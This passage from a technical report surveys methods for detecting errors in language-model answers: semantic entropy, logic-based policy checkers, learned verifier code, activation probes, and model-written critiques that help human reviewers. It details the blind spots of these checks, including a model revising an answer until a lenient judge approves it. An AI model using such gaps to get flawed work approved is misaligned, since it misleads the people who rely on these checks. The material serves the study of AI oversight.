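Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum *H*, 2.30. The checker flags an answer when *H* is above a threshold. According to Scientific American, the method separated correct from incorrect answers about 10 percent more accurately than alternatives such as asking a model to double-check its own work. Drawing ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as drawing one.

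The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the generator gives the same wrong answer ten times, *H* is 0, just as it would be for a correct answer repeated ten times. In the shop example, an outdated policy page could easily cause this kind of repeated error.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They asked open models trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary, so the correct answers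 look more suspicious on average.

Larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors. Common misconceptions are already hard to catch this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

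Models that reason at length before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, so that nothing else about the model changes. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ give the particular answer *a*, the chance that two of them coincide is

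*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If four of six wrong answers are the same and the other two match nothing, *C* = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Switching on reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. Errors also became rarer, with the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right falling from 37 to 14 percent on average. A checker therefore has fewer errors to find in a reasoning model's answers, but those errors more often match each other and so can look correct. Althoubi studied majority voting, not flagging, so the exact effect on detection is unknown.

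### Rules, code and formal logic

When explicit rules define what counts as a right answer, a program can apply them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) from Amazon Web Services.

The first stage runs once for each policy. A language model translates the document, one short passage at a time, into variables and rules. For a park's price list, one variable records whether the visit is in the low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75 percent of the regular fee. The system merges variables that mean the same thing and looks for rules that contradict each other. Staff can read the rules in structured English, test them on examples and ask for corrections.

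The second stage runs for each answer. A language model turns the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer claims to follow from them). A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together, then gives one of four main verdicts:

- **Valid:** the rules and premises guarantee the conclusion.
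- **Invalid:** they rule the conclusion out.
- **Satisfiable:** they allow the conclusion but don't guarantee it.
- **Impossible:** the premises themselves conflict with the rules.

In an example from Bayless and colleagues, a visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to enter the park in the low season. A chatbot wrongly answers that this is not enough. In the obvious calculation, the 40 percent senior discount reduces the $37.50 fee to $22.50, and a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax bring the total to $35.75. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them caps the discount at 25 percent, which raises the price before tax to $38.13. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the rest in cash, for a total of $35.34 including tax. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable", with the purchase as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 3.7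 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the chatbot's answer.

The solver's logic is exact, but the translation into logic is the work of a language model and can go wrong. ARc therefore makes three translations and, in its strictest setting, approves an answer only if all three support the same claim. Bayless and colleagues compared it with other checkers on questions about written policies, in which a third of the answers were wrong. Their counts give these rates, with every answer that a checker did not approve treated as flagged:

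| Checker | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 97.5% | 84.4% | 7.4% |
| Language-model judges, three out of three approve | 95.0% | 71.0% | 7.9% |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 84.4% | 46.5% | 12.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 85.0% | 28.7% | 9.5% |

Bayless and colleagues emphasise ARc's soundness of 99.2 percent, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. This number is easy to misread, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. ARc checked 1,566 answers and approved 176, 13 of them wrongly. An answer it approved was about as likely to be wrong as one approved by three unanimous judges, which approved nearly twice as many answers.

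Human correction of the rules helps. In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, ARc with automatically translated rules approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the test cases were new to those people, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. One fault was typical of policy documents. An early sentence denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these into two conflicting rules, so ARc classified an ordinary refund case as impossible.

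Checking with logic has a clearer advantage when a model keeps revising an answer until the checker approves it. In another test, Bayless and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions. The single Claude judge eventually approved 99.8 percent of the answers, including answers to all 14 questions that the source could not settle. ARc approved 23.6 percent, including an answer to only one of those 14 questions.

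Much simpler rules can fail too. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a statement with those in its source. In the benchmark run by Hobbs and Hinson, this rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported statements but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

Writing rules by hand takes time, and *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a system that tries to learn them from answers already marked right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, in which each function tests one property of an answer, such as its format or internal consistency. The system runs the sets on the marked answers and picks a promising one to revise, favoring sets that it has explored less and sets with fewer functions. The model then examines some of the wrong answers that passed and correct answers that failed, lists the loopholes and excessive restrictions,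 and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best set found, which has between one and six functions.

With GPT-5.4 writing the functions, the F1 score rose from 38.8 to 80.1 on competition maths and from 30.1 to 85.1 on tasks that require calls to outside software. The starting scores are less meaningful than they look, because a function that rejected every answer would score 38.8 on the maths problems if F1 was averaged over right and wrong answers, which is consistent with the published figures. Three of the five models tested started at exactly that score. On coding problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 never did better than a function that rejected every answer would.

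The final scores are also inflated because they come from the same marked answers that guided the search. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the finished functions to another model's answers to the same problems, GPT-5.4's set still scored 74.8 on maths but only 49.7 on the software calls, no better than its first attempt. The functions are not allowed to run code, so on coding problems they must judge a program by its text. Before and after the search, the most common checks were of format and structure, which can pass a wrong answer if it has the right form.

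### Reading a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer of the network. These numbers are its activations, or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that takes them as input and estimates the probability of an error, typically with the formula

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Once a probe has been fitted, this calculation costs almost nothing.

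Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. Open models wrote long answers containing many such details, real and invented, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. In a test with planted errors, this labelling procedure caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged details. The probes then learned to predict the labels from the models' activations, token by token. A date or name gets the score of its most suspicious token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

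On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A variant that also trains small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, this variant caught 72 percent of the invented details, while semantic entropy caught 39 percent. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they stopped the model from answering whenever the probe's score was high, reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

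The probe is meant to detect invented things, so it can miss false connections between real ones. In "Marie Curie discovered penicillin in 1928", the person, the drug and the year are all real, but Alexander Fleming made the discovery. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't provide.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoid needing access to the answering model's activations. A separate open model, the observer, reads the source, the question and the finished answer, and a probe trained on 15,090 labelled answers uses the observer's activations to detect answers with unsupported content. With four different observers, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.89. Asking the same four models directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73. The activations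 evidently contain information that the models' yes-or-no answers don't convey. These were small models, though, and within the Qwen family direct questioning worked better as size increased, so the gap may be narrower for a frontier model.

Studies disagree about how well probes work beyond their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it examined did no better than chance on unfamiliar data, but Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.88 on maths problems with probes trained only on factual details. The results may differ because the first paper looked at detectors for unsupported content in general. It recommends concentrating on narrower kinds of error and on specific passages, which is close to what Obeso and colleagues did.

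A high score can also exaggerate what a probe adds. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from everything visible outside the model, including the full response text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the model's activations raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement. For the other model they tested, a detector given only the identifier the model had written already reached an AUROC of 0.98.

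Probes that read the generator's activations are also worse at detecting self-consistent errors, which stay the same across samples and so defeat repeated sampling. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the AUROC of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding a second model's activations recovered part of the loss.

Combining methods can work better than using one alone. Rathmayr and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from their best probe and LettuceDetect, a small classifier trained to mark unsupported passages. The AUROC was 0.89 for the probe alone, 0.86 for LettuceDetect alone and 0.92 for the average. They chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights gave practically the same result.

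### What each method needs and what it cannot see

The last column shows each method's likely result on the refund draft from the previous section, which gives 60 days where the policy allows 30.

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot see | The refund draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | A well-aimed instruction, plus a source for facts outside its training | Plausible errors about facts it has no access to | Caught if the judge has the policy; passed if it doesn't |
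| Splitting and entailment | A source text | Errors in the source itself | Catches "60 days", but may miss the wrong "yes" without the purchase date |
| Repeated answers | Several more answers from the generator | Errors that the generator repeats every time | Caught only if the other answers give different periods |
| Rules, code and logic | Explicit rules, or many marked answers to learn them from | Anything the rules leave out or the translation gets wrong | Caught, including the wrong "yes", if the translation includes the 40 days |
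| Probe | Labelled training examples and a model with accessible activations | Kinds of error unlike those in its training | Uncertain; a probe trained on invented names may well miss it |

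## What did Saunders et al. find when people were shown a model's critiques?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in written answers. They trained a language model to write and criticise summaries, then paid reviewers to look for flaws in summaries, some with the model's critiques and some without. Reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They also found 45 percent of the errors that other people had deliberately hidden in the text, compared with 27 percent for reviewers without them.

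### One model that answers and criticises

The basic task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is a story whose narrator admires a quiet king who never gives orders and does everything himself. The story ends with the narrator thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question is about the story's setting, and the first answer is a medieval kingdom. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revised answer places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft.

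Contractors hired by OpenAI, whom the paper calls labellers, wrote more than 6,000 questions of this kind, with answers, about more than 2,000 passages. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. They chose topics that required more than a keyword search. For most passages, they also included a question that the text doesn't answer, where the right response is to leave the summary blank.

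The team collected its data in three rounds:

1. Labellers wrote questions and summaries, and the team trained a model on them.
2. Labellers rated that model's summaries from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect, and wrote critiques of them. Each critique had to name one specific flaw. Many labellers also rewrote the summary to fix it.
3. A model trained on those critiques wrote between 8 and 16 new ones for each summary, and labellers marked which of them were valid and helpful.

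The final model was trained on data from all three rounds together. For the summarising task, this included about 31,000 judgements of whether an answer had a flaw, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques. The same model could therefore answer questions, judge whether answers had flaws, write critiques and judge whether critiques were good. It also learned to rewrite answers.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model for all these jobs so that the critic would have all the knowledge the writer had. The critic had no additional knowledge, so if the model misread a passage while summarising it, it might misread it again while checking. But it was given the passage both times, so it didn't have to rely on memory.

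In the training data, an answer counted as flawed if a labeller wrote any critique of it, and labellers had to write one whenever they rated an answer below 7. The model therefore learned to predict whether a person would find something to criticise, which could be a false statement or just a clumsy phrase.

### Two scores that could control an automatic checker

When the model judges an answer, it has to reply "Yes" (there is a flaw) or "No". Before it produces either word, it assigns each a probability. Saunders and colleagues turned these probabilities into a score:

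critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The helpfulness score applies the same formula to the question of whether a particular critique is valid and helpful.

The scores are needed because the team's format fills in "Yes" before the critique begins, so the model always produces a critique, even of a perfect answer. Saunders and colleagues point out that the critiqueability score could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

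An automatic checker built this way would first compute the critiqueability score and pass any answer that scores below a set threshold. For the rest, it would write several critiques, score each one and discard the weak ones. If the Minecraft answer had a high critiqueability score, the checker would write the critique about the video game, and it would show that critique to the user if its helpfulness score was also high.

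The paper prints real scores for ten randomly chosen answers from the largest model, along with a labeller's verdict on each critique. These are the top-scoring critiques for three of them, plus the runner-up for the third:

| Question | Critiqueability score | Critique | Helpfulness score | Labeller's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to accompany Bach's motets | 0.18 | Should explain "a cappella" | 0.51 | Not helpful |
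| A woman's family | 0.48 | Should name her children | 0.95 | Helpful |
| Tension in a story about a couple | 0.88 | No evidence of the woman's "blunt anger" | 0.92 | Helpful |
| Tension in a story about a couple | 0.88 | The man's wish to ease the conversation isn't in the story | 0.89 | Not helpful |

With both thresholds at 0.5, the checker would pass the answer about Bach, which seems right. It would also pass the answer about the family without writing the critique that the labeller agreed with. It would flag the answer about the couple and show the user two critiques with nearly equal scores, one good and one bad.

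Those thresholds would flag five of the ten answers, and each of the five had at least one critique that the labeller judged helpful. Of the 20 critiques that the checker would show, 16 were helpful. But four of the five answers it would pass also had at least one helpful critique. Ten answers are far too few to estimate error rates, and a critique can be helpful without identifying a serious error. For one flagged answer, every helpful critique pointed out the same misspelling, "principals" for "principles".

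Developers still use scores of this type. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false or unsupported content, includes a detector that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Correct" as the score. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a released checker that replies "Yes" or "No" with a confidence score. The risks it checks for include statements that a given text doesn't support.

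### The experiment with reviewers

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues used longer passages than those in the training data, up to roughly twice the length, because they expected help to matter more on longer texts. They prepared three answers to each question. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote an honest one and a misleading one whose flaw was meant to be serious but hard to spot.

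Six other labellers then reviewed the answers to each question. Each saw one answer, either alone or with critiques from the model, and none had seen the passage before. They were told to write as many different critiques as they could but to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and they had no time limit.

Labellers in the assisted group saw up to eight critiques of the answer. The model wrote the critiques at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, so that they would vary. A program removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, with the highest first and the scores visible. Labellers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

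Labellers who saw the model's critiques found more flaws in all three kinds of answer. Without critiques, labellers found at least one flaw in 54 percent of the model's own answers and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found a flaw in 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9. The share of answers in which labellers found no flaw therefore fell by about half, from 46 to 22 percent.

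The help cost little time. Reviews took slightly longer, but only because people wrote more critiques, at about a minute for each extra one. An earlier trial compared different numbers of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per review | Flaws found per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 |

The gain in that trial was 77 percent with eight critiques and 43 percent with four. The team also showed reviewers quotations from the passage that supported each critique. The quotations saved reviewers a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. A simple program that highlighted words shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

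Assisted reviewers relied heavily on the model's critiques. They edited only 15.3 percent of the ones they adopted, and they adopted about as many as unassisted reviewers found in total. Their overall total was only about 50 percent higher, so they must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as unassisted reviewers did.

That could be a problem if the model overlooks something. In one published sample, the model wrote in its summary that the narrator of a story walks to a golf cart and finds a co-worker lying on the ground. An unassisted reviewer noticed that the narrator runs, called this a major error and gave the summary 4 out of 7. The assisted reviewer adopted a vague critique about "extraneous information", didn't mention the running and gave it 6. These were two different people, so the critiques may not explain the difference.

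### Were the extra flaws real?

A longer list of flaws is only useful if the flaws are real. Reviewers who see eight confident criticisms may accept some that are wrong or trivial, which would make an unhelpful model look helpful. Later work shows that this worry is realistic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people who saw a model's judgement and reasoning did worse than unassisted people on the cases the model got wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose.

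In one sample from Saunders et al., a poor critique seems to have lowered a reviewer's rating. The model had been asked about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and it listed the budget, taxation, customs, the census and others. An unassisted reviewer rated the answer 7 out of 7, while a reviewer shown critiques rated it 5 after adopting the criticism that it didn't call the Treasury the government's finance department. The question hadn't asked for that, and the model's helpfulness score for the critique was only 0.17.

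The team used the misleading answers to test for this. Each labeller who planted a flaw also wrote down the critique that would expose it. After the reviews, the same labeller checked whether the reviewers had found the flaw and judged whether each of their other critiques was valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
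| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 (± 0.07) | 0.96 (± 0.09) |
| Valid critiques that made a new point | 0.18 (± 0.05) | 0.24 (± 0.06) |

In one sample, the misleading answer claimed that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges. A reviewer working without the model's critiques listed two omissions but missed the false claim, while a reviewer who saw the critiques found it by adopting one of them.

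The gain on planted flaws is good evidence that the critiques exposed real errors, because these flaws existed before any reviewer or model looked for them. The size of the gain is less certain. The margins in the table are one standard error, which is narrower than the usual 95 percent interval. If we treat the two groups as independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 percentage points. The rise from 27 to 45 percent is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction describes it as 50 percent more planted flaws. Even with the critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

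The share of critiques that were valid was nearly the same for assisted and unassisted reviewers, which is also somewhat reassuring. But assisted reviewers wrote more critiques overall, and therefore more invalid ones. The published figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per answer with assistance and 0.23 without.

A larger gap is that every answer in the test contained a planted flaw, so the test can't measure a false alarm rate, which requires answers known to be correct. In this report's terms, the critiques raised the reviewers' detection rate from 27 to 45 percent while precision stayed at about 70 percent. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where serious flaws are rarer.

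Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure how accurately reviewers compared answers to the same question, taking the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the truth. Human-written critiques made a single reviewer significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques made reviewers faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. The team switched to counting flaws because the original design needed much more labelling to show an effect. The paper therefore shows that a model's critiques help people find more flaws, but it doesn't establish that they help people decide which answer is better.

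### Which flaws the critiques added

Labellers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one below. They also sorted flaws by type. A coverage flaw is relevant information that the summary leaves out, an accuracy flaw is incorrect information, and a coherence flaw is confusing or badly written text.

Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found more flaws of every type and every grade (minor, major and critical). The largest increase by grade was in minor flaws. By type, it was in coverage flaws, while reviewers found only modestly more accuracy flaws. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content.

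This limits how far the 50 percent figure applies to factual checking. A critic can nearly always name a detail missing from a summary, and whether that detail matters is partly a matter of taste. A false statement is usually more serious and easier to confirm against the passage. The planted flaws are better evidence about factual checking because labellers tried to make them severe, but they were also a mixture of false statements and omissions.

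However, checkers that test an answer sentence by sentence tend to miss omissions, such as the shop's receipt rule. A model trained on thousands of human complaints about missing content can at least suggest where to look for them.

### How far the results carry over

Nobody could say for certain which summaries were good, because the only standard was the labellers' opinions. When labellers compared critiques, they agreed only about 75 percent of the time. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra critiques were nit-picky, and that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

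Later researchers have used errors that are more clearly defined. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to real programming tasks, with bugs that people had inserted and described beforehand. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science and other fields, with experts' notes on what is wrong in most of the flawed ones.

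Such notes matter because a reviewer can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. On a set of difficult science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but noticeably worse at identifying the error. Similarly, the rise from 54 to 78 percent in the summarising experiment doesn't show whether the critiques were right, because it counts every answer that received one, whether or not it identified a real problem.

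The task was also easy. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. That leaves less for a model to add than there would be with a long research report, but it also let reviewers check a critique quickly against the passage. A critique of a difficult proof could take as long to check as the proof itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit would be larger or smaller on hard material.

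The reviewers came from the same pool of labellers who wrote the critiques used to train the model. Saunders et al. describe the effect as using the model to make labellers more careful at a task they already knew. Having learned from thousands of their critiques, the model could point out problems that an attentive labeller would notice but a tired one might miss. It had also learned which critiques these labellers consider helpful, so reviewers with other standards might accept fewer of them. Because the model only imitated human critiques, with no further training to find errors, it was unlikely to point out anything that no labeller would have noticed.

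### What this means for a checker working alone

In all of these experiments with reviewers, a person decided which critiques to accept. Reviewers saw up to eight and typically adopted about one. Many of the others were probably rewordings of the same point rather than mistakes, but an automatic checker would still have to choose among the critiques without a person's help. In a separate comparison, labellers judged the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people.

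The helpfulness score is sometimes a poor substitute for a reviewer's judgement. One misleading answer was about an article on a woman who lost her status as a convert to Judaism, and it omitted the violations central to the story, which were wearing trousers and leaving her hair uncovered. A model critique mentioned both, and the assisted reviewer adopted it. Its helpfulness score was 0.23, so a checker with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded it.

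Saunders and colleagues ran one test in which no person made the decision. They paired honest answers with misleading answers to the same question and measured how often they could identify the honest one from the model's scores, using two methods. The first compared the critiqueability scores of the two answers. In the second, the model wrote several critiques of each answer, and a high helpfulness score for the best critique was treated as a sign that the answer was bad.

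Writing more critiques made the second method more accurate, but it remained less accurate than the plain critiqueability score and seemed to be levelling off below it. A direct yes-or-no judgement was therefore more accurate and took less computation for a checker that only has to flag bad answers. A critique is still useful for telling someone what to fix. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score was too high for valid but trivial complaints, which can be made even about an honest answer, and they expected a score trained on severity to work better.

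## Can a model find the flaws in its own answers?

Saunders and colleagues asked in 2022 why a model that can recognise a flaw in its answer would write the flaw in the first place. They gave the usual reply, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This works for slips. For example, a model that writes "60 days" after misreading a refund policy may well notice the mistake when it compares the sentence with the policy again. The reply works less well for errors caused by gaps in knowledge, because the model still has those gaps when it checks.

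Later experiments broadly fit this distinction. Models often correct errors that researchers plant in their text, and they repair answers well when they can test them against explicit conditions. They catch far fewer of their own mistakes, and reviewing its answers can make an accurate model slightly less accurate.

### Self-critiques improve as models grow

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability, all trained to write summaries and criticise them. Labellers found flaws in more than 85 percent of the weakest models' summaries, but in less than 70 percent of the strongest models'. The flaws that remained in the better summaries were also harder to criticise. Criticising its own work was therefore harder for a larger model, yet labellers judged more of its self-critiques helpful. This was true both across all summaries and among only those in which labellers had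 found a flaw themselves.

The training data included more critiques of larger models' summaries, which may have favoured those models a little. Saunders and colleagues thought this effect was minimal, but they were less sure that the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs instead of having it imitate people. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, so the 2022 trend is only indirect evidence about current models.

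The team also trained models on four artificial tasks for which a program could judge every answer and critique:

| Task | What the model had to do | What a valid critique had to name |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds | A clause that does not hold |
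| Alphabetising | Sort a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| Reading | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

Self-critiques of wrong answers generally improved with model size here too, but less consistently than for summaries. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the improvement was a fundamental trend.

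### Do self-critiques lead to better answers?

In a further test, the model wrote a summary, criticised it and rewrote it to address the critique. The system then kept whichever version had the better critiqueability score (or flaw score), so the rewrite did not automatically replace the original.

This helped the larger models, but small models gained little or nothing, and the results were exceptionally bad when the system had to accept their rewrites. Even for large models, a critique worked better than a plain request to improve the summary only if the model wrote several and used the one it scored as most helpful.

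Eight critiques and a rewrite take roughly as much computation as eight new summaries, and picking the best of eight new summaries worked about as well as critiquing and rewriting. Picking the best of eight rewrites made without critiques seemed to work better than either. The results were noisy, but they give a developer who only wants a better answer little reason to generate critiques.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

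Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can explain all the flaws it detects. To put writing, detecting and criticising on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability produces:

- G (generation) is the quality of an average answer.
- D (discrimination) is the quality of the better of two answers, as picked by the model's own flaw score.
- C (critique) is the quality of the better of two answers, as picked by critiques. The model writes one critique of each answer, a person grades how severe each flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins. An unhelpful critique counts as the least severe.

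One measure of quality is how often labellers prefer the picked answer to a single answer from the same model. G is then 50 percent by definition, and a perfect picker scores 75 percent if no two answers are equally good. To see why, call the two candidates A and B, and let A also be the single answer used for comparison. Half the time A is better, so the picker chooses A, and comparing A with itself counts as half a win. The other half of the time B is better and wins outright:

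½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

With *N* candidates, the same reasoning gives 1 − 1/(2*N*). (Against a new third answer, a perfect picker would win only two times in three, because the third answer has a one-in-three chance of being the best.)

When answers are simply right or wrong, many comparisons end in ties, and the highest possible win rate is lower. If 60 percent of answers are right, a perfect picker finds a right one in 84 percent of pairs. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate is (1 + 0.84 − 0.60)/2, or 62 percent.

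D and C were both better than G, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. D was higher than C for 3-SAT and for summaries, where the gap was about the same at every model size. C was higher for addition, reading and alphabetising.

C includes outside help that the flaw score does not, so the cases in which C was higher do not show that a model can explain more flaws than it detects. In the addition task, a model can guess that some digit is wrong, and the program then reveals whether the guess was right.

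This makes the result for summaries more striking, because people checked the critiques and using them to pick answers still gave worse answers than using the flaw score. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one reduced the difference but did not seem to remove it.

Where the flaw score picked the better summary and the critiques did not, the model may not have identified a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could have recognised a labeller's writing style and learned that this person's summaries tend to draw criticism, which would let it predict a flaw correctly without finding one. That can't explain the result for 3-SAT, where a program wrote the training examples.

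Recchia and colleagues found a similar difference in more recent models, although they tested solutions supplied to the models and not the models' own. The table shows the best score by any model on each task:

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the error that experts named (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 0.69 |
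| Problems based on theorems | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The two columns use different measures, so the exact differences between them mean little. Some of the shortfall comes from the experts' notes. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 named the same first error as the expert only 79 percent of the time, even when it was given both the correct and the flawed solution.

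The lowest score was for arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in the reasoning in 40 percent of cases, and human experts agreed with the reference notes in only 26 percent. A checker may easily pass faulty reasoning if the conclusion is correct.

### Early tests of self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, without sources, tools or other help. On a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two, or 13 fewer correct answers in total. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8 to 38.1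 percent after one review. Huang and colleagues think the request for a review pushed the model towards other options, which often look relevant too.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This method raised GPT-4's score on GSM8K to 97.5 percent. A system that revises only wrong answers can't lose any correct ones, so even random changes would tend to raise its score.

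Some other gains came from a poor first instruction. In one writing task, the revision request explained the requirements better than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first request, the model scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered its score to 75.1 percent.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with six models on eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning. Each model criticised and corrected its own solutions. For five of the models, the average score fell by between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points. It rose by 3.3 points for the sixth, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

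That gain is weaker evidence for self-critique than it looks. o1-mini first scored only 20.1 percent on a set of college maths problems, while the other five models scored between 40 and 46. This was odd, because o1-mini beat most of them on harder maths. Self-critique raised its score to 44.1, about level with the others. Its first score on a science test called ARC was also oddly low. Many of these first answers may have been badly formatted or incomplete rather than badly reasoned. Without those two tests, o1-mini would have lost 2.9 points on average, mainly because it dropped 23 and 28 points on two other science tests.

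### The same error in a model's own text and in a user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025) separated these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error in two positions. In one example, the model was asked for the sum of 1 and 1. When "The answer is 3" was placed at the start of the model's own reply, the model continued from there and ended without a correction. When the user wrote the same sentence, the model explained that the answer is 2.

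Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

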